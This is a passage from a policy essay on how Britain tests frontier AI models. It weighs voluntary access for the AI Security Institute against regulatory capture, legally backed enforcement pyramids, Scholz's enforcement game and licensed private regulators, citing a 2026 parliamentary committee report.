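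Early testing could help if a law later requires "adequate" testing. Somebody would have to decide what is adequate, and officials who have spent years running tests can do that better than officials who have not. The companies would also already have staff and secure systems ready for outside testers. The institute's 2023 founding paper suggested that the institute might develop methods for checking whether companies comply with regulations. In February, Narayan told MPs and peers that the institute already shares its understanding with Ofcom, the communications regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

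But nobody has said when the learning stage ends. The government once planned to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a legal basis that would strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By December 2026 Britain had neither the rules nor the legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute had warned of something like this in 2024, pointing out that an earlier government had promised to make its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, which made the centre less effective.

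### What happens if the goodwill runs out

Companies that grant access voluntarily can withdraw it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Narayan himself had called Britain's access "very tenuous".

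He replied that nobody had found anything better. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a law to obtain models before release, while Britain, without a law, had early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This was a fair point on 8 July, but the European Commission's power to demand access took effect on 2 August, so the comparison now depends on how the Commission uses that power. Another reply is that companies have a reason to behave well over this model because they expect to deal with the same officials over the next one.

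On 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as in aviation and medicines. The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law because frontier AI comes mainly from the United States and China, and a British law could leave the country without access to it, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He may be right, but if so, Britain's problem is its weak bargaining position, which trust does little to fix. If a company would rather leave the British market than accept compulsory tests, its voluntary cooperation is not very secure either.

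Good relations with a company also do not bind the company's own government, as the US export controls of June 2026 showed.

### What companies choose to show

When a tester has no legal powers, the company decides what it can test and when. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, put two examples to Narayan in July. The institute had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and it had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan denied that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the Business and Trade Committee more detail. Both could be right, since testers can study a model's dangerous abilities at length and still get the finished version too late.

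Outsiders have little chance of finding out which companies give the institute early access to their models. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

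Supporters of this view can reply that experienced testers know what to ask for, and that companies hide things from regulators too. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) offers evidence for the second point. It discusses laws that make firms write their own safety plans, an approach that suits fast-changing industries. Firms can exploit knowing more than the regulator and treat the plan as a box to tick. In Lori Bennear's study of American states, such laws cut toxic releases by 30 percent, but the difference had disappeared after six years. A law would therefore not stop companies from being selective, but it would allow officials to punish a misleading answer, which the institute cannot do.

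### What would count against the view

More successful tests would be only weak evidence that trust leads companies to cooperate, because a company that wants free security advice would cooperate whether or not it trusted the testers.

The European Union offers a better comparison. If the AI Office begins to use its access powers and companies respond with late, narrow answers drafted by lawyers, that would support the case for trust. If the Office gets the same models just as early, with more inside information, then trust was not necessary for access. A fair comparison would have to allow for the two bodies' different levels of expertise. If developers keep releasing their best models in Europe, Reynolds's fear about a British law will look exaggerated.

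It would also be damaging if a developer on good terms with the institute turned out to have known of a serious danger and kept quiet, or if a company cut back access after a critical report. Trust is of little use to a tester if access depends on the findings being welcome.

The claim that trust speeds up later law is harder to test while there is no law. If Britain legislates and builds on the institute's methods, that will support the claim. If officials go on learning for years and no rules follow, it will become hard to believe that building trust was a first step towards law. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but that leaves open what would make it necessary. Ministers could make the claim easier to judge by saying what they need to know before they act.

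## The case for keeping a distance

The weekly calls that build trust between testers and companies also worry people who study regulatory capture. An official who talks to the same few engineers all year may begin to judge a model as those engineers do. People who take this view want officials to keep their distance from companies and not depend on them for access, esteem or a next job. They often cite Boeing's relationship with the US aviation regulator, or the Irish privacy regulator, which oversees some of the largest technology firms.

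Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. It can happen without bribes or bad faith. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good policy has not captured them, and neither has one that benefits from a mistake officials made on their own. Researchers have described several quite different ways this influence could work, and some fit AI testing much better than others.

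### What companies and officials can offer each other

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry buys. The state can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Consumers lose, but each loses so little that few organise against it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled entry to the American airline business since 1938 and had not allowed a single new trunk airline.

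The equivalent in AI would be a licence so expensive that only existing developers could afford it. Metcalf (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety rules are particularly open to this sort of abuse because powerful companies can use them for economic or political advantage. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the Baptists who made the moral case for bans on selling alcohol and the bootleggers who profited from them. In this account, the Baptists are the people who sincerely worry about AI.

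One version of the capture argument leads to fewer rules rather than more distant officials. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, starts from Stigler and concludes that courts should mostly apply existing general law to AI, since large technology companies would shape any new rules to suit themselves. Some companies also find it useful to accuse regulators of being captured. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate warnings about capture, and cite a study of Boston in which talk of captured taxi regulators helped to legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire business.

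There is little sign so far that AI developers want to use rules to shut out rivals. Companies using policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. One expert thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts were worried about weak rules or no rules. Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that an AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens.

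Voluntary testing involves an exchange, although it excludes nobody. The company gets security advice, the right to say that a government has examined its model, and perhaps less pressure for a law. The government gets access and something to announce. OpenAI has also contributed money to the AI Security Institute's research grants. All of this is lawful and mostly public. The risk is that each side comes to value the arrangement enough to avoid upsetting the other.

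### Who supplies the information

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described a different mechanism in "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture" (2010). American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignored an important one. Commenters can send as much material as they like. Without lying to or bribing anyone, a company with plenty of lawyers and engineers can therefore submit so much technical material that officials spend their time answering it and poorer groups give up trying to follow the argument.

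Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information, and counted the evidence that each comment cited. Businesses cited less than most other groups. Comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses.

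The study weakens the idea that AI companies are overwhelming officials with evidence, at least through public comments. But citations are an imperfect measure of the volume and difficulty of the material, which were Wagner's concern. The study also could not measure the comments' effect. Tran and colleagues point to earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and to the advantages that AI companies have in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings.

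A testing body depends on the developer for most of what it sees, so the more likely problem is too little information. The experts called this channel "information management", in which a company withholds facts or shares them selectively. One of them cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models at a time when publishing such details was still normal. A tester can't know what a company left out unless somebody mentions it, which is a reason to build rapport but also not to rely on it.

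Companies can also influence how officials measure safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies' safety techniques and evaluation frameworks can work as means of legal influence. A company that has built a respectable test can argue that officials should accept it in place of a rule. Tran and colleagues take the paper to show how technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. This is a fair concern about joint research, such as the AI Security Institute's work with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous capabilities, because the developer probably knows how to improve the test but also has an interest in one that its models can pass.

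### Shared views, status and future jobs

James Kwak (2013) asked why American financial regulators had been so easy on banks before the 2008 crash. In his chapter "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis", he argued that officials more readily accept a view from people they consider their own kind, look up to, or know socially. Officials influenced in this way are sincere, which makes cultural capture hard to detect. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly thought that targeted remedies for it would not work.

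None of those experts thought that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak's regulators had identified with finance, but seven mentioned status. Technical expertise carries great weight in AI policy, and one expert said that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But the interviews were about American policy in general, at a time when government testing had barely begun. They provide little evidence about the staff of testing bodies, some of whom have worked for developers and would have good reason to feel comfortable with them.

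*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) lists overlapping professional networks and regulators' dependence on information from industry among the subtler routes to capture. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the industry knows about the problem. In testing, overlapping networks would most likely lead testers and developers to miss the same dangers. Testers who learned the work at a developer may look for the dangers that developers already look for, and agree too quickly that a fix is good enough. The AI Security Institute's priorities do resemble those of the companies' own safety teams, but they also resemble the concerns of intelligence agencies, so the resemblance alone does not prove that professional networks shaped them.

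The revolving door could work through any of these channels, and people who worry about it often conflate two concerns. A recruit from industry may bring along the industry's assumptions. An official who hopes to join the industry may go easy on a future employer, though one who wants to be hired for expertise might be demanding to demonstrate it. Wei's experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Several expected it to matter more once there were rules, because the people who wrote them would be "highly sought after". One noted that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to review conflicts of interest properly.

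### Whether close regulators are gentler

The sociologist Donald Black used "relational distance" to mean how little people take part in each other's lives. He proposed that people are more likely to use the law against strangers than against those they know well. If this holds for regulators, an agency close to its industry would tend to prosecute less and rely more on persuasion.

Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite tested the idea in *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), a survey of 96 Australian agencies that regulated business, and found support for it. Agencies tended to be less formal when they oversaw a few firms in a single industry and the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms. Agencies that oversaw many different kinds of company relied more on formal enforcement.

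A survey like this cannot show that close contact with firms made agencies enforce the rules more gently. An agency that already prefers persuasion will probably visit firms more often, and one with thousands of firms to watch has little choice but to apply standard rules. Less formal enforcement is also not necessarily worse. Bardach and Kagan, who described how legalistic inspectors lost the confidence of the managers they visited, would say it is often better.

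By these measures, the relationship between frontier AI developers and the bodies that test their models is about as close as any in oversight. There are only a handful of developers, the same people deal with each other for every new model, and some of them used to be colleagues. The AI Security Institute has no formal powers, so its case can't show whether closeness makes an overseer slow to use them. The EU AI Office does have formal powers, and it sent its first formal requests, in August 2026, mainly to firms with which it was not already in informal contact. Black's theory would predict this, but the Office may simply have had no need to write formally to companies that were already answering its questions.

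### How much influence researchers have found

The interviews by Wei and colleagues are still the main attempt to find out which channels matter in AI. The experts they interviewed worked in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The table shows in how many interviews experts called each channel important.

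| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape the research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or share them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
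| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, presents or invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slow down official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

These figures reflect what a small, non-random sample of informed people had noticed. Agenda-setting may rank first partly because it happens in public, while outsiders rarely see private favours. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but they were concerned about how much influence it had.

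Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed, and call on policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten involved the revolving door, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in office.

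The total needs careful interpretation. The list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which fall far short of controlling a regulator. The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles found by systematic search. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to measure how far capture occurs, and their work is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as evidence that the tactics succeed.

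### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that people used the word far too freely. They proposed that anyone alleging capture should have to show that:

1. There is a reasonable account of what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. Policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
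3. The industry intended the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also distinguished between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a different agency. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the regulation less useful, but the regulation still does more good than harm.

The standard is hard to meet even in cases that look obvious. The blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a "textbook example". Its staff had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies. Yet in Carpenter and Moss's own book, Christopher Carrigan argued that capture was a poor explanation of the agency's failings. The agency had to collect revenue from drilling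 as well as police it, and politicians of both parties wanted the oil and the money. An agency with two missions can neglect one of them even without industry influence.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has to test American models and also defend American companies against foreign regulation. Wei and colleagues list neglecting one of two missions as a possible outcome of capture. However, an administration that openly wanted less regulation gave the center its second mission. Companies may have encouraged this, but showing that they caused it would require evidence of what they asked for.

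The evidence on AI testing does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing regulatory capture today. The public interest is difficult to define, since the experts named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. A narrower benchmark would be easier to defend, such as giving testers enough time with the right version of a model before release. But policy has not clearly moved away from that benchmark, because governments had no such access before 2023 and have since gained some.

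The best candidate is probably President Trump's decision in January 2025 to revoke the order that had made developers report their safety tests, which reduced oversight. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a developer, gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal on other grounds, and Musk had publicly backed California's AI safety bill in the summer of 2024, so he seems unlikely to have pushed for the repeal. The third part of the standard is therefore not met.

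Capture could exist without anyone being able to prove it, because much of the relevant evidence is secret, including the renegotiated American agreements and any changes that companies ask for in a test report. Carpenter and Moss's standard suits a historian with an archive better than an official deciding whether a deputy may join a developer next month. Officials can reasonably guard against conflicts of interest without first proving that those conflicts have done harm, provided nobody describes the precaution as a finding of harm.

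### The need to recruit from industry

Wei and colleagues accept the objection that a testing body without people from industry would test poorly, and they advise governments to weigh limits on staff movement against the need for technical skill. They also recommend funding public salaries, government expertise and civil society, so that there are more qualified people who have never depended on a developer.

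Some evidence also suggests that industry ties do less damage than the theory predicts. In "In and Out of the Revolving Door" (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and separated three attitudes often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and not being tough. These were distinct, so an inspector could sympathise with a struggling home and still be strict with it. The effects of capture were weak and depended more on the situation than on a fixed type of captured inspector. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture needed remedies for particular situations, which counts against a general ban on hiring from industry.

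AI testers are more exposed to pressure from industry than those inspectors were. An inspector who angered one nursing home had many others to visit, and had legal authority to inspect. A testing body that angers one leading developer may lose access to a large part of what it exists to study. If capture depends on the situation, one would expect more of it among AI testers. The remedy would be to change the situation, for instance by having one group of officials negotiate access and another write up the findings, or by barring staff from testing a recent employer's models.

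More hostility between regulators and companies would not necessarily help. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, and compares two ways for a government to pay those regulators. A bounty for each unsafe company caught defeats its own purpose, because companies behave safely when they see a capable regulator, and the regulator then catches nobody and earns nothing for having become capable. It worked better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they missed something they should have found. The model is simplified and concerns private regulators, but a government could apply the idea to its own testers. After each serious incident, an outsider could check whether the testers had missed the danger, or had found it but been too deferential to the company.

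## The case for cooperation backed by law

The flexible inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan admired could overlook a harmless breach partly because managers knew the inspectors could penalise a harmful one. People who want AI testing backed by law start from this point. They agree that officials learn more from willing companies than from frightened ones, and that officials who depend on goodwill may become too lenient. They think legal powers help with both problems, as long as officials seldom have to use them. The best-known statement of this idea is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, the criminologist who surveyed Australian agencies with Grabosky.

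### The enforcement pyramid

When the book came out, most regulators believed in persuasion, while most academics who studied them believed in deterrence. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including nursing homes and coal mines, and he thought both camps misjudged business people. Managers wanted both to make money and to behave responsibly, and the same manager could act on either motive at different times. Persuasion alone will fail when the manager is thinking about money. Punishing first insults a manager who meant to comply, and it takes up the regulator's staff time, since a punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines".

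Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend starting with cooperation, punishing a company that takes advantage of it, and forgiving the company once it complies again. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. The enforcement pyramid puts it into practice. In their example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, the regulator climbs one step at a time, and only when the step below has failed:

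1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Temporary closure, or suspension of a licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the tougher the top step is, the less often the regulator will need it, because companies can see what they face if they refuse to cooperate.

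The middle steps of enforcement matter as much as the top one. A regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air can almost never use it, and the station knows this. Gradual escalation also discourages stalling, because a company that expects to negotiate a deal eventually has good reason to delay unless delay makes the penalty worse.

By this standard, the EU's AI Act comes closest to a full pyramid, with dialogue at the bottom, then information requests and fines, and withdrawal of a model at the top. The UK's AI Security Institute has only the bottom level. In June 2026, the United States had voluntary agreements at the bottom and export controls at the top, with little in between.

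Penalties can also help people inside a company who already want to comply. One nursing-home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Coal mine safety directors took inspectors aside and showed them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Safety staff at an AI developer might likewise find it easier to get two more weeks of testing if a regulator could demand it.

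Most of this evidence comes from interviews and observation, and some of it weakens the case for legal backing. Even where authorities never prosecuted, inspectors often persuaded profit-making homes to do costly things. Chester Bowles estimated from his experience at the wartime US Office of Price Administration that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey if the threat to the 5 percent was credible. These proportions are one practitioner's judgment, so they are weak evidence.

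The claim about the top step also has a limit. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Fining a software company is very different from armed struggle, but a penalty that looks illegitimate could also provoke resistance.

### Scholz's enforcement game

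Braithwaite arrived at tit for tat through fieldwork. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) derives the same strategy mathematically, assuming that firms care only about their costs.

Scholz treats enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In his air pollution example, each cell of the payoff table gives the pollution the agency prevents in a year and the yearly cost to the firm.

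| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The 100-ton and 75-ton outcomes are rough versions of two real cases in California. Scholz made up the other two outcomes. If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whichever approach the agency takes, and the agency prevents 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. They end up with 75 tons at $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

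Repeated meetings can change this. To use simpler numbers, suppose that in each round a firm gets 5 for evading a lenient regulator, 3 when both sides cooperate and 1 when both are hostile. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one. Assume for now that the regulator always notices evasion and stays hostile from then on.

A firm that always complies gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A firm that evades gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

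3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and so

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Scholz's pollution figures also give a threshold of 0.5. He put *d* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on a 20 percent cost of capital, so most firms should cooperate. But *d* also depends on how likely the firm thinks another round is, and it is zero if the firm believes the current round is the last. An AI developer that expects its next model to decide who leads the industry may care very little what officials think of it afterwards.

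Tit for tat is more forgiving than the regulator in this calculation, and a firm could try to exploit that by evading every other round. Whether this beats steady compliance depends on the firm's payoff in the round when it has gone back to complying but the regulator is still punishing it. If the firm loses something in that round, with a payoff of −1, a *d* of 0.5 is still enough to make evasion no better than steady compliance. If it loses nothing, with a payoff of 0, *d* has to be at least 0.67.

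### When the regulator may not notice

Scholz assumes that each side knows by the end of a round what the other has done. This is a generous assumption for AI, where a company can withhold a worrying internal result from officials.

Let the regulator catch evasion with probability *q* in each round. Evading gains the firm 5 − 3 = 2 now. If the regulator catches it and stays hostile, the firm loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, which is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. The expected loss has to be at least as large as the gain:

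*q* × (3 − 1) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 − 3

*q* ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − *d*)/(*d*(3 − 1)).

The regulator needs to catch only one evasion in four (*q* = 0.25) if companies are patient (*d* = 0.8), but two in three (*q* = 0.67) if they are in more of a hurry (*d* = 0.6). It also has to catch more if it forgives sooner, about 63 percent of evasions at *d* = 0.8 if it punishes for a single round, worth −1 to the firm.

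If the regulator has no power to punish, a firm it catches evading still gets 5 in the next round. Evading then brings in 5 a round and complying brings in 3, however patient the firm is and however often it is caught. A testing body does have some influence, since it can stop giving security advice or publish a critical report. But if this reduces an evading firm's payoff to 2.5 a round, the firm loses only 0.5 a round compared with complying, and at *d* = 0.8 the testers would have to catch every evasion.

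The dilemma applies to findings a company would rather not have, such as one that delays a launch, and not to security advice the company wants from an honest test.

The model also leaves out a lot. Courts, politicians and campaigners appear only as fixed influences on the payoffs, although in practice companies lobby all of them. Each firm acts as a single decision-maker, which Braithwaite's fieldwork contradicts. The model's rounds are all alike, whereas one AI release could do more damage than all the earlier ones, and punishing the developer afterwards would not undo it. Finally, the agency in the model wants only to serve the public, which rules out regulatory capture.

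### A third party at the table

Repeated dealings make cooperation possible, but they also make capture more likely. The usual protections against capture are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff, or have one agency oversee several industries. The article *Tripartism* points out that all three also make cooperation harder to establish.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a third party instead. The state would give public-interest groups a seat in negotiations between regulator and company, and help pay for their participation. One representative for each relevant interest might be enough, and other groups could compete for the seat. These representatives could object if the regulator was too soft, and confirm when a flexible deal was sensible.

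Scholz's cooperative case shows why this might be useful. The California firm changed its production process instead of installing the scrubber the law required, which cut emissions further at a lower cost. The agency could not openly approve the change, so the firm reported its progress in formal letters, which the agency would discuss only by phone. To an outsider this would look a lot like capture, but a local residents' group with access to the measurements could have seen that the air was cleaner and told the difference.

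*Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the 1992 book does not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough. A public-interest group acting as the third party has its own funders and reasons to exaggerate or stay on good terms, so it may need watching too.

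Secrecy is the bigger difficulty in AI testing. A representative with security clearance could see classified results but could not share them with the group's members. It would probably be easier to start with the testing process, such as how long the testers had, which version they received and whether the company fixed the problems they found.

A parliamentary committee can do a little of this work. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), on 13 October 2026 MPs questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees about safety, put the employees' evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

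### Ten gaps in British law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose 11 members come from three parties, published its report on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models, and makes recommendations on each. The table groups the gaps by what officials would gain if each were filled.

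| What officials would gain | Gaps the committee identified |
|---|---|
| Standards to enforce | No definitions of acceptable harm and risk; weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release; no required safety evidence before release; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Ways to find out | No statutory access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
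| Consequences for companies | No power to restrict or halt deployment; inadequate liability and redress |

In terms of Scholz's game, the second row raises the chance of catching evasion and the third penalizes it. Statutory access alone would therefore be a fairly weak reform. Officials could insist on seeing a model but could do little about what they found, and a company might pay a small fine rather than hand over an embarrassing result. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already proposed a dedicated regulator with combined powers to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

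On liability, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers are far too free to pass responsibility for harm on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations are often smaller and less able to prevent it.

The November report did not expect a testing law to be enough. It set out five approaches and asked the government to explain how they would fit together:

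- Targeted laws and regulation for known risks
- A statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- A framework of digital rights, with remedies
- Criminal penalties for using models to do harm
- International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A general duty to prevent harm would suit a technology that changes quickly, since Parliament would not need to name each test in advance. It would also leave courts and regulators more to argue about. That may be why the committee also wanted the government to define acceptable risk and answer to Parliament for those decisions.

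Ministers have moved closer to the committee's language but have not promised the laws it called for. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Answering Byrne's questions at a hearing on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The experts doing the verification might work inside the developers. Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". None of them in itself gives officials a power to use when a company refuses to cooperate. Within a week the business secretary had rejected a testing law. The government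 had not yet replied formally to the report; it normally has two months, which would put the deadline in mid-January 2027.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Clark, proposes keeping regulation mandatory but giving most of the daily oversight to private firms. This is meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into tests, and industry standards leave decisions about values to people whom voters cannot remove.

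Under the proposal, a government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes, and audit them afterwards. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods, including AI systems that check other AI systems. They doubt governments would build these themselves.

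Licensed private regulators could help with pay and recruitment because they could compete with developers for staff. However, a developer that picks its own regulator may pick a lenient one. This is a familiar problem with auditors, and an audit reform in the Indian state of Gujarat tried to fix it. The scheme therefore relies on the government noticing when a licensed regulator has become too lenient, which also requires technical skill.

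Bova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model of such a market. Low-quality regulators cost less to run, so paying every regulator the same flat fee gives none of them a reason to improve. How often good regulators detect unsafe work matters most. In the model, the regulator penalizes a company by slowing its development, which may let a safer rival overtake it. Such a delay might be a useful middle step in an AI pyramid, since losing a few weeks could matter more to a leading developer than a fine. Bova and colleagues find that private regulators balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does, but only with a vigilant government regulator behind them. A country without the expertise to run one would have to build it first.

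### Whether compulsion produces minimal compliance

Supporters of voluntary testing worry that companies under legal orders will do only what the law requires. Scholz's other California case supports this concern. After long legal battles, the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. It spent more than $3 million a year to prevent at most 75 tons of pollution. An AI company could respond similarly to a demand for access by providing a slow connection and putting a lawyer on every call.

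Yet the firm that cooperated was also under a legal duty, and it had reason to look for a better method because the alternative was an expensive scrubber. The comparison is therefore between two ways of enforcing a law, and it offers little evidence of what either firm would have done without one. Even as a comparison of enforcement methods it is rough, because the cases came from different districts and Scholz's figures for them are partly illustrative.

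Ayres and Braithwaite also worry about companies that follow only the letter of the law, and one of their remedies seems well suited to AI. In "enforced self-regulation", each company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. A developer could set out when it will test a model for help with biological weapons and what result would delay release. It would be answerable for keeping to those rules, and could propose new ones as its models changed. But the company may write easy rules, or treat them as paperwork after a few years, as Bennear's findings on state pollution laws suggest.

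Dangers unknown to officials would remain a problem. A legal duty to report serious incidents would help a little, and protection for whistleblowers would probably help more.

### Developers in other countries

The developers of most leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. A British law could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, much as the EU does for its own market. But if the only penalty is to ban the model, Britain is in the same position as the regulator with one television licence to revoke. A ban would deprive British businesses of a tool their competitors have, so the developer may not believe the threat. Exclusion from government contracts or fines based on British sales would be smaller penalties and therefore more believable.

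Voluntary cooperation has not made Britain's position secure either, since British access was interrupted in 2026. Braithwaite addressed a similar problem in poor countries, where governments struggle to take tougher action against powerful corporations. Braithwaite's answer was "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in other organisations to add pressure. Britain could similarly agree with other governments on which tests they will all require. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Hadfield and Clark suggest mutual recognition, under which one country accepts a check that a licensed regulator has carried out in another, so developers would not have to repeat the same test in each country.

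These arrangements would work best for models that companies run on their own computers and sell as a service. Once a developer in another country has published a model's weights, anyone in Britain can copy them, and a later order to the developer will not remove the copies. Britain would need an agreement that applies before publication, and China would have to cooperate because its developers are releasing more and more open-weight models.

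## The case that public pressure decides when oversight comes

By late 2026 Britain had much of what it would need for an AI testing law. The AI Security Institute had about three years' experience of testing, and a parliamentary committee had listed ten gaps for a law to fill. But the government was unwilling to introduce one. Some political scientists would expect this, because they think governments seldom impose costly duties on a powerful industry until voters are following the issue, however well or badly officials and companies get along.

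### How attention rises and fades

The best-known account of voters' attention is Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs, an economist, thought that public alarm about a problem has only a loose connection with how bad the problem is. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be later.
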